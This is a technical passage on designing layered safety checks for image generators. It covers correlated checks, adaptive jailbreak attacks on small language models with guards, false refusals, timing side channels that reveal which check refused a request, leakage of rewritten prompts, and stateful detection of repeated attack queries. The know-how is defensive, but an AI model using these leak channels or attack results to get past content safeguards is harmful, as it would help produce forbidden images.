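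OpenAI's scores are probably good because one check works from words and the other from a picture. Two vision-language models examining the same finished picture would probably behave more like Yang's two judges. Using models from different companies may not help much. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.3 and 1.4.

Yang also found that making a check more accurate doesn't necessarily make the whole system safer. New rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but the language models together would already have stopped every additional action the rules caught. For an image service, this is a reason to choose new training examples from the cases that all the checks miss, instead of from everything that one classifier gets wrong.

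These tests didn't include a deliberate attacker, and Yang doesn't claim to have proved that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rules were also weak outside the areas they were written for, missing 53% of the forbidden actions in one collection. A check this inaccurate can add little even if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other checks.

### What changes when someone is attacking

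Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around a small language model, Vicuna-7B, and tested them against an automated attack that adapted to whatever defense it faced. They tried 100 harmful requests in three runs. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguards. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses, reduced this to 3% by itself. That left little room to measure what the other six contributed, so the researchers also tested those without it.

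Together, the six safeguards let through 57% of the attacks. The best one alone let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered this by only about seven percentage points. The researchers had predicted that the combined system would let through only 47%, based on how many harmful requests got past all six when they attacked each separately. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

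Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14%, which is far too optimistic. This is partly because the model already resisted 26% of the attacks without any safeguards, and multiplying the rates counts that resistance again for each safeguard. An image service would make the same mistake if it counted every harmless result as a catch, because many provocative prompts produce safe pictures anyway. OpenAI avoided this by starting from images that broke the policy.

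The number of blocked requests can be misleading for the same reason. On a second language model, Llama 2, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but had almost no effect on how often attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed without it.

The safeguards often failed on the same harmful requests, but the researchers couldn't attribute this to similarities between particular safeguards. Two runs of the attack against the unprotected Vicuna model also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Excluding the strong classifier, how easily each request worked against the unprotected model explained 71% of the association between the safeguards, the same effect as in the example with easy and hard requests.

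The exact numbers don't carry over to image services. Vicuna and Llama 2 are small, old models, and several of the safeguards have no close equivalent in an image pipeline. An image service can also examine the finished picture, which provides evidence that isn't in the prompt. But the strong classifier let through 19% of a different kind of automated attack, which shows why a single test isn't enough. Until someone tests the combined system against an attacker who adapts, readers should treat the weak dependence OpenAI found between checks as a favorable result from one set of prompts.

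### What remains after an external filter

People who run open models often add an image filter that someone else made. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. One model they tested was Bagel, an open model from ByteDance that understands and generates both text and images. They generated ten images from each of 30 unsafe prompts and used a moderation service to measure the share that was unsafe. For Bagel, that share averaged 0.473, and it was still 0.267 after an external filter removed the images it recognized as unsafe.

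Of the 300 images, about 142 were unsafe before filtering and 80 afterward, so the filter caught about 44% of the unsafe images. These counts are approximate because the moderation service agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 400 images.

The filter was even less effective for some other models. On longer versions of the same prompts, the published scores imply that it caught 32% of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 28% from Janus Pro and none from TokenFlow. It probably caught none from TokenFlow because that model can't produce sexually explicit pictures, and the filter may recognize little else. If so, the usefulness of the same filter as a layer would depend on which generator it is paired with, and it would be useless for some.

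The Bagel result comes from one filter working alone on prompts chosen to be unsafe, so it doesn't estimate the remaining risk in a commercial service with several checks. To bring the score from 0.267 to 0.01, a second check would need to catch about 96% of the unsafe images the first filter missed. Its recall on all unsafe images could be much higher than its recall on those difficult ones.

Switching to a more capable generator can also remove accidental protection. Leng and colleagues tested 50 complicated prompts and found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images about 80% of the time, nearly all of which the moderation service labeled safe. Bagel produced damaged images less than 5% of the time. Stable Diffusion, the older design, was safer partly because it failed to follow the prompts. Replacing it would send more harmful images to the output check, even if users wrote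 the same prompts.

### False refusals add up

When any check can refuse a request, every new check can also add false refusals. With two checks, the share of acceptable requests that the service refuses is

f₁ + f₂ − P(both refuse)

Five checks that each wrongly refuse 1% of acceptable requests would together refuse 4.9% of them if their mistakes were independent, but only 1% if they all refused the same requests. A provider therefore wants checks that miss different violations but wrongly refuse the same acceptable requests. Getting both may be hard, because checks that interpret prompts differently are likely to disagree about acceptable requests too.

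OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between preventing violating output and accepting legitimate requests. It covers the image generator that OpenAI introduced in March 2025 as part of GPT-4o, its general-purpose model. The chat model could refuse a request before calling the image tool, and separate checks covered the prompt and the output. OpenAI measured the system with and without the chat model's refusals, using two scores. The safe score is the share of cases with no violating output, and the second score is the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse.

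| Test data | Safe score without chat refusals | Safe score with chat refusals | Not over-refusing, without | Not over-refusing, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On prompts from human testers, chat refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but false refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. In the real-world scenarios, each rate changed by only 0.3 percentage points. The testers were trying to find the system's limits, so their acceptable prompts were probably much closer to the forbidden ones than most requests are.

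A small increase in the false refusal rate can affect many people. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 violations among a million daily requests, raising both recall and the false refusal rate by one percentage point would catch 10 more violations and refuse 9,990 more legitimate requests each day.

The trade-off also varies by category. For erotic content in the human testers' data, chat refusals raised the safe score from 0.971 to 0.979 and lowered the other score from 0.912 to 0.884, a loss of 2.8 points compared with 8.5 for all categories together. A provider could keep an extra check for the categories where it works well and switch it off elsewhere.

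Adding up separate false refusal rates can also underestimate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 acceptable prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts in total, but the complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the text that the language model receives, and together they caused new refusals. Image services have similar components, such as rewriters and methods that correct the embedding, so they can't rely on separate tests either.

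A threshold that works on ordinary requests may fail on borderline ones. The researchers had set one of their safeguards to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the acceptable prompts in this test.

### Adding, ordering and removing checks

A formula can add delay and computing cost to the earlier trade-off between extra catches and false refusals. A new check is worth adding if

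V × r × H > A × f × F + N × c

V, A and N are the numbers of violating, acceptable and total requests. The check's incremental recall is r, and f is the share of acceptable requests that only this check would refuse. H is the harm prevented by catching one violation, F is the harm done by one false refusal, and c is the cost of running the check once plus the harm of delaying the user.

This formula gives the number of false refusals for each extra catch, but someone still has to judge how bad a violation is compared with a false refusal. In the same service, a check with an incremental recall of 8.8%, like OpenAI's prompt check, would cause about 11 false refusals for each extra catch if it wrongly refused an additional 0.1% of acceptable requests. OpenAI's Images 2.0 results cover only violating images, so they don't include the false refusal rate needed to calculate this ratio for the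 real system.

Before a new check goes live, the provider can run it silently and record what it would have refused. The records need to separate refusals from cases the check passes to a human or a stronger model. Yang found that this distinction can reverse a conclusion. One judge missed 1.4% of forbidden actions if requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not. Such requests should count as catches only if someone reviews the cases in time.

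For checks that only accept or refuse, the order doesn't change which requests get through, but it can change the cost. Suppose check A costs a per request and stops a share p of all requests, while check B costs b and stops a share q. Running A first costs a + (1 − p)b on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − q)a. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when

a/p < b/q

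The check that takes less time per blocked request goes first. This saves little in normal traffic because nearly every request passes and has to go through both checks. Running the prompt checks at the same time makes more difference. If they take 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, users wait 0.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The service can also start generating the picture while the prompt checks are running, as long as it doesn't deliver anything until they finish.

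Another arrangement is to run the small check on every prompt and send only suspicious ones to the large check. This takes less computation and reduces false refusals, but the joint miss formula no longer applies. Anything the small check misses never reaches the large check, so their combined recall can't be higher than the small check's recall. This arrangement may be acceptable for mild gore if a good image check follows, but it is a poor choice for blocking sexual images of children.

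The order of the components affects the outcome when one of them changes the prompt or the picture. If the provider moves a rewriter or a correction step, it has to measure the combined system again.

To decide whether to remove a check, the provider can turn off only that check in a test and count the new misses. It should remove only one check before measuring again. If two image classifiers catch the same 95 of 100 violating pictures, each has an incremental recall of zero. Either can be removed, but removing both would lose all 95 catches unless another check covers them. The provider should also examine the results by category before removing anything, because a check that adds almost nothing overall may be the only one that catches a rare and severe harm.

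## Making refusals alike in timing and content

Each added check is another point at which a request can stop. If the service replies as soon as one check fails, the user can often work out which one failed from the reply's timing or content.

In a hypothetical service, the prompt check takes 0.5 seconds, the rewriter 3 seconds, the generator 10 seconds (40 steps of 0.25 seconds) and the image check 1 second. A finished picture arrives after 14.5 seconds. A refusal arrives after 0.5 seconds if it comes from the prompt check, about 8.5 seconds if it comes from a detector halfway through denoising, and 14.5 seconds if it comes from the image check. Even if all three refusals have the same wording, a user can tell from the timing which check refused the request. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a system's behavior rather than its answers.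 Villa and colleagues used response times to determine where DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 had stopped a request.

A refusal should reveal only that the attempt failed. If it also shows how far the request got, someone who wants a forbidden picture can use that information to improve the next attempt. Running several prompt checks at the same time hides differences in their timing only if the service waits for all of them to finish before refusing.

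### Random delay averages out

Adding a random delay to every refusal does not prevent users from telling the prompt check and the image check apart over repeated refusals. If the service adds between 0 and 20 seconds, a single refusal that arrives after 15 seconds could come from either check. But the delay raises both average refusal times by 10 seconds, to 10.5 and 24.5 seconds, so the gap between them is still 14 seconds. The average of n such delays has a standard deviation of 20/√(12n) seconds, which is only 1.8 seconds for ten refusals. A late check also keeps its higher minimum, as Villa and colleagues point out, so no refusal from the image check can arrive before 14.5 seconds.

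In *Time is NOT on Your Side*, Schinzel tested how many measurements it takes to detect a timing gap despite random delays. He took a million measurements for each of 20 timing gaps, then added random delays of different sizes. With delays of up to 1 millisecond, about 16 measurements were enough to detect a gap of 0.3 milliseconds. He used a single idle machine with its network cable unplugged, so measurements over the internet would be noisier. But the gaps in an image service last seconds, so ordinary network noise does little to hide them.

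### Borrowing the timing of successful requests

Villa and colleagues suggest delaying refusals so that their timing matches that of successful responses. The service first records how long successful requests take and fits a distribution to those times. When a check refuses a request, the service draws a random time from the distribution and withholds the refusal until that much time has passed since the request arrived. For example, if a prompt fails after 0.5 seconds and the service draws 13 seconds, it waits another 12.5 seconds before sending the refusal.

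To see whether this was feasible, they fitted curves to the measured times of successful responses. D is the largest gap between the measured and fitted cumulative curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the fitted curve were correct. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| System | Fitted curve | D | p | Responses implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Log-normal | 0.0629 | 0.894 | About 80 |
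| DALL·E 3 through the API | Gamma | 0.0447 | 0.190 | About 580 |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | Gamma | 0.0626 | 0.108 | About 370 |

A gamma distribution is a natural choice for DALL·E 3 because it can describe the total time of several successive steps, such as rewriting and then generating. None of the three tests rejected its curve, but that is weak support because, with 80 responses, a test rejects a curve at the 5% level only if D exceeds about 0.15. If the researchers tested each curve on the same responses they had fitted it to, which seems likely, the test was also too lenient.

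More importantly, they tested only the curves. They did not delay any refusals and check whether someone could still tell the stages apart, so their claim that the refusals would be indistinguishable from successes is a prediction. A provider doesn't need a fitted curve anyway, because it can draw delays from its own records of recent requests. It should use requests with the same settings, since a large picture takes longer than a small one.

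### When the check finishes after the drawn time

The image check causes a problem for this method. It refuses a picture only after the service has generated it, by which time the drawn moment may have passed. The service can't send the refusal in the past, so it sends it at once. An image-check refusal therefore goes out at

max(A, T)

where A is the time when the check finishes and T is the drawn time. A prompt-check refusal goes out at T, because the prompt check nearly always finishes first.

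The difference is easy to calculate if image-check refusals take as long as successes. Let F(x) be the share of successful responses that arrive within x seconds. The share of prompt-check refusals that arrive by then is also F(x). An image-check refusal arrives by then only if both A and T are below x, which has probability F(x)². The gap between the two shares is

F(x) − F(x)²

The gap between the shares of prompt-check and image-check refusals that have arrived by time x is largest where F(x) is one half, and there it equals 0.25. For example, if successful responses are spread evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, half of the prompt-check refusals arrive within 15 seconds, compared with a quarter of the image-check refusals. The maximum gap is the same whatever the shape of the curve, so a better fit would not reduce it.

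The simplest fix is to send image-check refusals without added delay, since they already take about as long as a success, and to hold only prompt-check refusals until a randomly drawn response time that imitates a success. This works for two stages but not for a detector that stops some runs midway, because those runs may also last longer than the time drawn for them if that time is short.

A more general fix is to sample only the remaining time. When a check refuses a request, the service picks a recent successful request with the same settings, looks up how long that request took from the same point to the end, and waits that long. The wait is never negative, so no refusal overruns. Almost no time remains after the image check, so its refusals go out immediately. Refusals and successes take the same total time as long as refused requests reach each stage as quickly as successful ones. That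 may not hold for a reasoning model, which could spend longer on a borderline picture than on a picture of a heron.

### Matching successes or only each other

Refusals only have to match each other in timing and content, so that a user can't tell which check refused. They don't have to take as long as producing a picture, because a user who gets a refusal already knows that the request failed.

The timing of successful responses is still a convenient model for refusals, because the latest refusals take about as long anyway and the service can't make them faster. But the provider could choose another common time. For example, it could hold every refusal until 25 seconds after the request, if no check ever finishes later than that. This is simpler than drawing delays at random and leaks less information, but it makes people wait longer for a refusal.

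Making refusals take as long as successful requests matters more if someone other than the user can observe the timing, such as the operator of an office network. Even then, matching the timing alone would not hide the result, because a picture is a much larger file than a refusal. If a service shows previews while the picture forms, a request that fails at the prompt check never produces one, and no delay can hide its absence. The service would have to give up early previews or accept that users can tell early refusals from late ones.

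### Defenses from other systems

Other kinds of software have had this problem for decades. The most direct solution is to do the same work whatever the secret is. Where possible, Schinzel recommends running both branches of the program and using only the result that is needed. This is hard to do well even in cryptographic code. In *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels*, Braun, Jana and Boneh (2015) call the usual instruction-by-instruction approach in such code brittle and difficult to get right.

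To do the same work for a refused request, an image service would have to generate the forbidden picture and discard it. For sexual images of children, this would create the material the policy is meant to prevent. The service could instead generate a picture from a fixed harmless prompt, which would give realistic timing at any load. In the earlier example of a million daily requests, with 950 violations caught and about 1,000 false refusals, this would add roughly 0.2% to the day's computation. A flood of forbidden requests would add far more, so most providers will prefer to delay the refusal without computing anything.

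The table compares ways to do that.

| Defense | When the refusal goes out | Difficulty for an image service |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case delay | At the longest time any check could need | One very slow run can set the wait for everyone |
| Random delay | At the real time plus a random amount | The delay averages out |
| Bucketing | At the next of a few fixed times | Early and late refusals still fall in different buckets unless there is only one |
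| Keyed delay | At the real time plus an amount fixed for each prompt by a secret key | Large gaps need very long delays |
| Predictive mitigation | On a schedule that lengthens when a result is late | A few slow runs can double the wait |
| Drawn time | At a time taken from successful responses | Late refusals overrun |
| High-percentile floor | At a time that nearly all results meet, or later if the result is late | Early refusals wait nearly as long as the slowest ones |

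Schinzel himself proposed the keyed delay. It is the same each time a request is repeated, so averaging repeated measurements does not remove it. However, it protects only some inputs. His demonstration used a gap of 250 microseconds and delays of up to 1,250 microseconds, which puts about 80% of the fast responses in the range where slow ones also occur. The rest arrive too early to be slow responses. For a gap of 14 seconds, covering the same 80% would require delays of up to 70 seconds, which no user would tolerate.

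Predictive mitigation limits how much information timing can leak in total. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a component that sits in front of the system and releases each result on a schedule. A follow-up, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers), extends this to services with many users. In one version, every late result doubles the predicted time. If an image service starts with a prediction of 16 seconds and a refusal takes 18, later refusals wait for 32. To limit these delays, each type of request can have a few late results of its own before late results of other types also lengthen its wait.

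On a web page that needed 49 separate requests, Zhang and colleagues kept the possible leak below 850 bits per 100,000 requests and added about 30% to the loading time. In the strictest setting, the loading time almost tripled. Without protection, 100,000 refusals could leak up to 200,000 bits, since identifying which of four checks refused a request takes two bits. The 850-bit limit is a strong guarantee, but an image service with only a few stages may not need the extra mechanism.

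The newest defense in the table, the high-percentile floor, comes from work on language models. Many language model services save intermediate results in a cache and reuse them when a new prompt starts with the same words as an earlier one. The reply then starts sooner, which can reveal that another customer has sent the same text. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays such replies so they look like replies that didn't use the cache. It does this only after it detects signs of probing, so most users notice no delay.

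Making cached replies look like uncached ones is the same task as making an early refusal look like a late one. Yan and Zhang tested several ways of choosing when to release a reply. They trained a classifier to tell cached replies from uncached ones after 20 measurements of each prompt. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

| Release time | Classifier score | Average added delay (milliseconds) |
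|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all recent slow replies | 0.67 | 10 |
| Drawn from the slowest 30% | 0.55 | 12 |
| Drawn from the slow end of a fitted log-normal curve | 0.58 | 23 |
| Floor at the 97th percentile, plus a margin | 0.53 | 35 |

The drawn times did worse, and the results for the two restricted versions varied widely between runs. Yan and Zhang attribute the leak to the uncached replies in their test being slower than typical recent ones, which made some disguised replies come out too early. An image service could have the same problem if pictures that fail the image check take longer than pictures that pass. The test involved only three runs of each method and delays of milliseconds, so the exact scores don't apply to an image service. But it is direct evidence that a well-fitted curve doesn't guarantee that drawn times will work.

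The floor avoids the problem by sending nearly all refusals after the same delay. If image-check refusals take between 10 and 20 seconds, evenly spread, the 97th percentile is 19.7 seconds. All early refusals and 97% of late ones go out at that point. The other 3% go out when they are ready, so their timing still reveals that they came from the image check. Mirage's margin of 20% would raise the floor to 23.6 seconds and cover these too, but someone whose prompt the service refused at once would wait nearly nine seconds longer than with a drawn time averaging 15 seconds.

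When a language model writes the refusal and the service sends it word by word, delaying only the first word makes the others pile up and then arrive in a burst. Mirage, as Yan and Zhang describe it, avoids this by delaying every word by the same amount. A service that sends a fixed message all at once doesn't have this problem.

### Testing the delays

A provider can test the result directly, because its own records show which check made each refusal. It collects 500 refusals from each of two stages, timed from outside the service, and alternates between the stages so that both meet the same load. It then applies a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. At the 5% level, the gap shows a difference if it exceeds

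1.358 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.086

For example, if 260 of 500 prompt-check refusals arrive within 15 seconds but only 205 of 500 image-check refusals do, the gap is 0.52 − 0.41 = 0.11, and the delays fail the test. The drawn-time method without a repair for late refusals should fail easily, with an expected gap of 0.25.

A gap below the test's threshold doesn't prove that the stages are alike. The floor at 19.7 seconds leaves a gap of about 0.03, which a test with 500 refusals per stage would usually miss. With 5,000 per stage, the threshold falls to 0.027, so the test has a reasonable chance of detecting the gap. The provider should decide the smallest gap it wants to detect before choosing the sample size.

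Four stages make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. Dividing the 5% by six to correct for this raises the threshold for each pair's test statistic to about 0.105 with 500 refusals per stage.

This test is also weak at the extremes, where a few very late refusals can reveal which stage refused but barely change the curves. A classifier trained on groups of refusals can serve as a second test to catch such differences, as Yan and Zhang did with each group's average, minimum, spread and several percentiles. A score near 0.5 is reassuring, but they acknowledge that a better classifier might still find a difference.

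### Load and waiting time

Response times change during the day. If successful requests take about 12 seconds at night and 20 seconds in the evening, a service that uses the night's records to time its early refusals will send them too soon in the evening. A fitted curve like those for DALL·E describes response times only for the period in which they were measured, so the service needs to replace it regularly.

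Mirage updates its target continuously. It models the time for an uncached reply as

a + bL

where L is the length of the prompt, a is the fixed overhead and b is the extra time per word or part of a word. It refits both numbers to recent replies and then adds an allowance for the slowest ones. An image service could use the number of denoising steps in place of L. In the example service, the overhead is 4.5 seconds and each step takes 0.25, so 40 steps give 14.5 seconds. After a switch to a four-step version of the model, the same formula gives 5.5 seconds. A provider that kept the old target would send prompt-check refusals after 14.5 seconds and image-check refusals after 5.5, which would reveal the stage just as clearly as before.

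Holding refusals takes very little computing power. Yan and Zhang delay replies at the gateway, which passes them to the user, so the graphics processors can go on to other work. Stopping a run midway still saves computation, even though the user waits as long as before. In the example of a million daily requests, holding about 1,950 refusals for 14 seconds each keeps fewer than one connection open on average. But 500 forbidden requests a second would keep about 7,000 open, so the service needs to limit how many requests each user can send. It should apply that limit before any safety check, so that the "too many requests" message depends only on how many requests the user has sent.

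Delaying refusals mainly inconveniences people whose acceptable requests the service wrongly refuses. A designer who has to reword a prompt three times loses about 40 seconds instead of one or two. A provider could reasonably delay refusals only for its most serious rules and refuse mild gore immediately. The timing would then reveal which stage refused a request for mild gore, but that information is less useful than it would be for the most serious rules.

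### Codes, rewritten prompts and interface data

Giving refusals the same timing does not hide which check failed if the reply identifies it. Google Cloud's separate codes for prompts and images help developers fix their applications, but they also reveal the stage. To hide the stage, a service would need to use the same public code for a rule at every stage and keep the name of the check in its own records. The wording, length and format of the message should match too. This is easiest with fixed text, since a language model that writes each refusal may describe a rejected prompt and a rejected image differently.

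Usage records can also reveal which check blocked a request. If the service charges for pictures that the image check blocks but not for refused prompts, users can tell from their bill which check acted.

Some services return the rewritten prompt along with the picture. This shows users what the rewriter added, but it also shows which words it removed or softened, and so how it applies the policy. Villa and colleagues recommend withholding it. In a chat product, telling the language model to keep the text secret isn't enough, because users may persuade the model to repeat it. They propose deleting the text from the conversation after use:

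1. The user asks for a picture.
2. The language model writes the longer prompt.
3. The image generator uses that prompt.
4. The service replaces the longer prompt in the conversation with the word "REDACTED".

The language model can't repeat text it no longer receives. If the user later asks for a variation, the service can restore the longer prompt while the model writes the next one, then remove it again. The researchers describe this design but report no test of it. Restoring the prompt is the weak point, because the new prompt could carry details of the old one into the picture.

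Redaction also makes the rewriter harder to correct. Someone who gets an unwanted jogger in the heron scene can't tell whether the rewriter or the generator added him. As a compromise, the provider could describe additions in plain language ("added a person on the path") without returning the full text. It would still withhold what the rewriter removed for safety reasons, so some users will get a different picture from the one they asked for and won't be told why.

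An app may also receive data that it never displays, such as progress messages or internal error types. Villa and colleagues recommend sending only what the interface needs. Developers can check for differences by recording everything the server sends for refusals at each stage and comparing the recordings field by field. The recordings should be identical except for values that should differ every time, such as a reference number.

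### Remembering refused prompts

Villa and colleagues also suggest a cache of refused prompts. When a check finds a prompt unsafe, the service stores it and refuses identical requests without running the other checks. Entries expire after a limited time so that mistaken refusals aren't permanent. The cache saves computation and prevents repeated measurements of the same prompt at later stages. It would also stop a retry from overturning a refusal, which was the problem with Gemini's inconsistent handling of medical images.

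But the cache can refuse a remembered prompt much faster than the other checks can refuse a new one. If a new prompt takes 0.5 seconds to fail and a remembered one takes 0.01, a user can tell from the timing that the prompt is in the cache. If all users share the cache, the user may also learn that someone else tried the same prompt. Yan and Zhang studied a similar cache that stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. Without protection, their classifier separated stored answers from new ones almost perfectly. Once they delayed the stored answers to match new ones, it did no better than chance. A refusal cache needs to delay stored refusals in the same way, and separate caches for each account would protect privacy further. The service could also store the release time with the prompt, so that repeated requests get the same delay and a user can't average out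 random variation.

Deciding which refusals to store is harder, because the image check rejects a single picture rather than the prompt. If the service stores the prompt after one picture fails, it will refuse every later request for that prompt, even though most of the pictures might be fine. Storing only the prompt check's refusals is fairer, but then some refused requests will succeed when repeated and others never will, and adding a delay can't hide that difference. For the most serious rules, a provider may prefer to store both kinds of refusal.

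The cache must also match the whole request, including any uploaded picture and the settings, not just the prompt's text. The provider should clear the cache whenever the policy or the checks change, or the system will keep using verdicts based on the old ones.

### What the user should be told

A uniform refusal conflicts with the user's interest in an explanation. The student who asked for a surgical diagram needs to know that the rule on graphic injury caused the refusal and that the policy allows educational illustrations. If she sees only "we can't create this image", she won't know what to change and may remove the medical terms that would have helped her case.

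Providers can avoid most of this conflict by telling the user which rule led to the refusal but not which check applied it. They already publish their policies, and OpenAI even describes the order of its checks, so users can find out that a rule on gore exists. They still can't tell how far a particular request got. The message can also include a reference number for an appeal, which lets a reviewer look up the prompt, the picture and the verdict of each check without showing them to the user.

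If only one stage enforces a rule, naming that rule in a refusal reveals which stage refused the request. For example, if a service checks for personal information in prompts but not in pictures, a refusal for personal information must have come from the prompt check. The provider can prevent this by applying the rule at both stages, which also improves enforcement, or by grouping several narrow rules under one public name.

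If the prompt was fine and only the picture failed, the best advice is to try again, but a uniform refusal can't include it because it would reveal that the image check refused. The service can instead make a second attempt itself before replying. Users then get more of the pictures they are entitled to, although a refusal after two attempts takes about 25 seconds in the example service instead of 14.5. The provider would have to include these longer requests when it sets the release time, or make second attempts only for rules where it doesn't hide which stage refused.

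For mild violations, a quick, specific explanation is probably better than secrecy, because false refusals are common and a forbidden picture does limited harm. For requests for sexual images of children or instructions for weapons, the provider has better reason to delay the refusal and say little. Even then, it should offer an appeal, since the user may have asked for something the policy allows.

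## Logging decisions and acting on patterns across requests

The reference number on a refusal helps with an appeal only if the service has recorded what happened to the request at each stage. The same records show when two checks have begun to disagree, and they let a detector judge a series of requests together.

### One record per request

The service gives each request an identifier on arrival, and every stage adds an entry under that identifier. The table shows an invented record for the medieval battlefield request, using the example policy that grades graphic injury from 0 to 3.

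| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Request 4821, conversation 77, account 09 (a pseudonym) |
| Product and settings | App, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 40 steps |
| Original prompt | "a medieval battlefield at dusk" |
| Rewritten prompt | 120 words, including "fallen soldiers in the mud" |
| Prompt check on the original | Score 0.31, grade 1, allow |
| Prompt check on the rewrite | Score 0.64, grade 2, correct |
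| Image check, first attempt | Score 0.71, grade 2, try again |
| Image check, second attempt | Score 0.22, grade 1, allow |
| Versions | Policy 12, rewriter 3.1, encoder 2, generator 2.4, prompt check 5, image check 8 |
| Seeds | One for each attempt |
| Output hash | A short code computed from the delivered file |
| Final outcome | Delivered after correction |

The scores show how close each decision was. If grade 2 starts at 0.60, the rewritten prompt was 0.04 above the threshold, and a slightly different rewrite might have gone through without correction. If the same prompt gets a different answer a week later, a reviewer can use the version numbers to tell whether the policy, the rewriter or a check has changed.

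A check that didn't run needs an explicit log entry, such as "timed out" or "skipped". If the field is blank, someone will eventually count it as a pass. Explicit entries also give the provider its simplest alarm, a count of delivered pictures without an image-check verdict. That count should be zero, and anything higher means some requests are getting around the check.

The generator produces its starting noise from a number called the seed. With the seed, the rewritten prompt and the same versions and settings, the provider can recreate a blocked picture for an appeal instead of storing it, although the result may differ slightly on other hardware. The provider should never recreate sexual images of children.

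### Turning disagreement into an alarm

Suppose the image check blocks 0.5% of pictures whose prompts passed the prompt check overall, but 3% for prompts in one language. As mentioned earlier, this is a sign that the prompt check is weak in that language.

The provider has to decide how many blocks justify an alarm. If 200 prompts a day pass in that language, the normal rate of 0.5% means one block a day on average, while 3% means six. At the normal rate, six or more blocks would happen by chance on about one day in 1,700, so a provider that watches 40 languages of this size would get a false alarm about every six weeks. If it set the alarm at four blocks, it would get a false alarm on more than half of all days, and the staff would soon ignore it. For a language with only 20 prompts a day, the provider can count blocks over ten days instead.

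An alarm can have causes other than a faulty prompt check. One account may have sent most of the blocked requests, so the provider should count accounts as well as pictures. The rewriter may have changed that morning, which the provider can check from the version numbers. Or the image check may be wrongly flagging harmless lettering in an unfamiliar script, in which case a person has to examine the pictures.

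Suppose the rate stays at 3% for five days, which gives 30 blocked images, and reviewers find that 24 of them break the policy. The prompt check then has a gap, and some violating images have probably reached users. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, the image check caught 129 of the 156 violating images that the prompt check had missed, or 83%. At that rate, there would have been about 29 violating images in total, so about five would have reached users.

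The alarm works only if the image check is reliable in every language. If the image check can't read the script on a hateful poster, both checks miss the poster and the block rate stays low. A sudden fall in the block rate also needs investigating, because either a broken image check or a safer generator would cause it.

### Detecting a series of similar requests

Some patterns appear only when the provider compares requests. Methods that compare them are called stateful because they keep information about earlier requests. They began as a defense for image classifiers, which an attacker can try to fool by submitting many slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for such a series of similar pictures instead of judging each picture separately.

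Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made the comparison fast enough for large services. Their system gives each submitted picture a fingerprint in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It arranges the values in one long row and takes every overlapping stretch of 20 or 50 values, depending on the dataset.
3. It turns each stretch into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The hash includes a secret value.
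4. It keeps 50 of these numbers and discards the rest.

Two nearly identical pictures share most of their 50 numbers, while unrelated pictures share very few. If a new picture shares more than 25 of these numbers with an earlier one, Blacklight treats both as part of an attack.

In tests of five attack methods on four image classification tasks, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On average, it needed two to seven queries to detect four of the methods and 19 to 48 to detect the fifth. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

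Rejecting the queries worked better than banning the account. The 2019 method flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack, because it cleared its memory after each detection on the assumption that the provider would ban the attacker. In *Blacklight*'s comparison, persistent attackers still succeeded against this method 78% to 100% of the time. Rejection also harms legitimate users less, since a mistake affects only one request. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 200 requests has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent, so banning people after a single flag would soon remove many of the most active customers.

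A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. When the team lowered the threshold from 25 shared numbers to 15, Blacklight caught more of the attacks that made larger changes to the picture, but false alarms rose from 0.0% to 0.74% on one dataset. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate such systems can reach. Blacklight's perfect results come from its own developers, and a later paper by Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) is titled *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*.

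### What changes for an image generator

Blacklight's fingerprints can't be used on prompts, because two prompts can describe the same scene in different words, so a text-to-image service would have to compare embeddings instead. The harder problem is that ordinary users also send many similar requests. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that people edit their prompts within a session more than they edit web searches. A detector based on similarity alone would probably flag a designer who was repeatedly revising a prompt for a poster.

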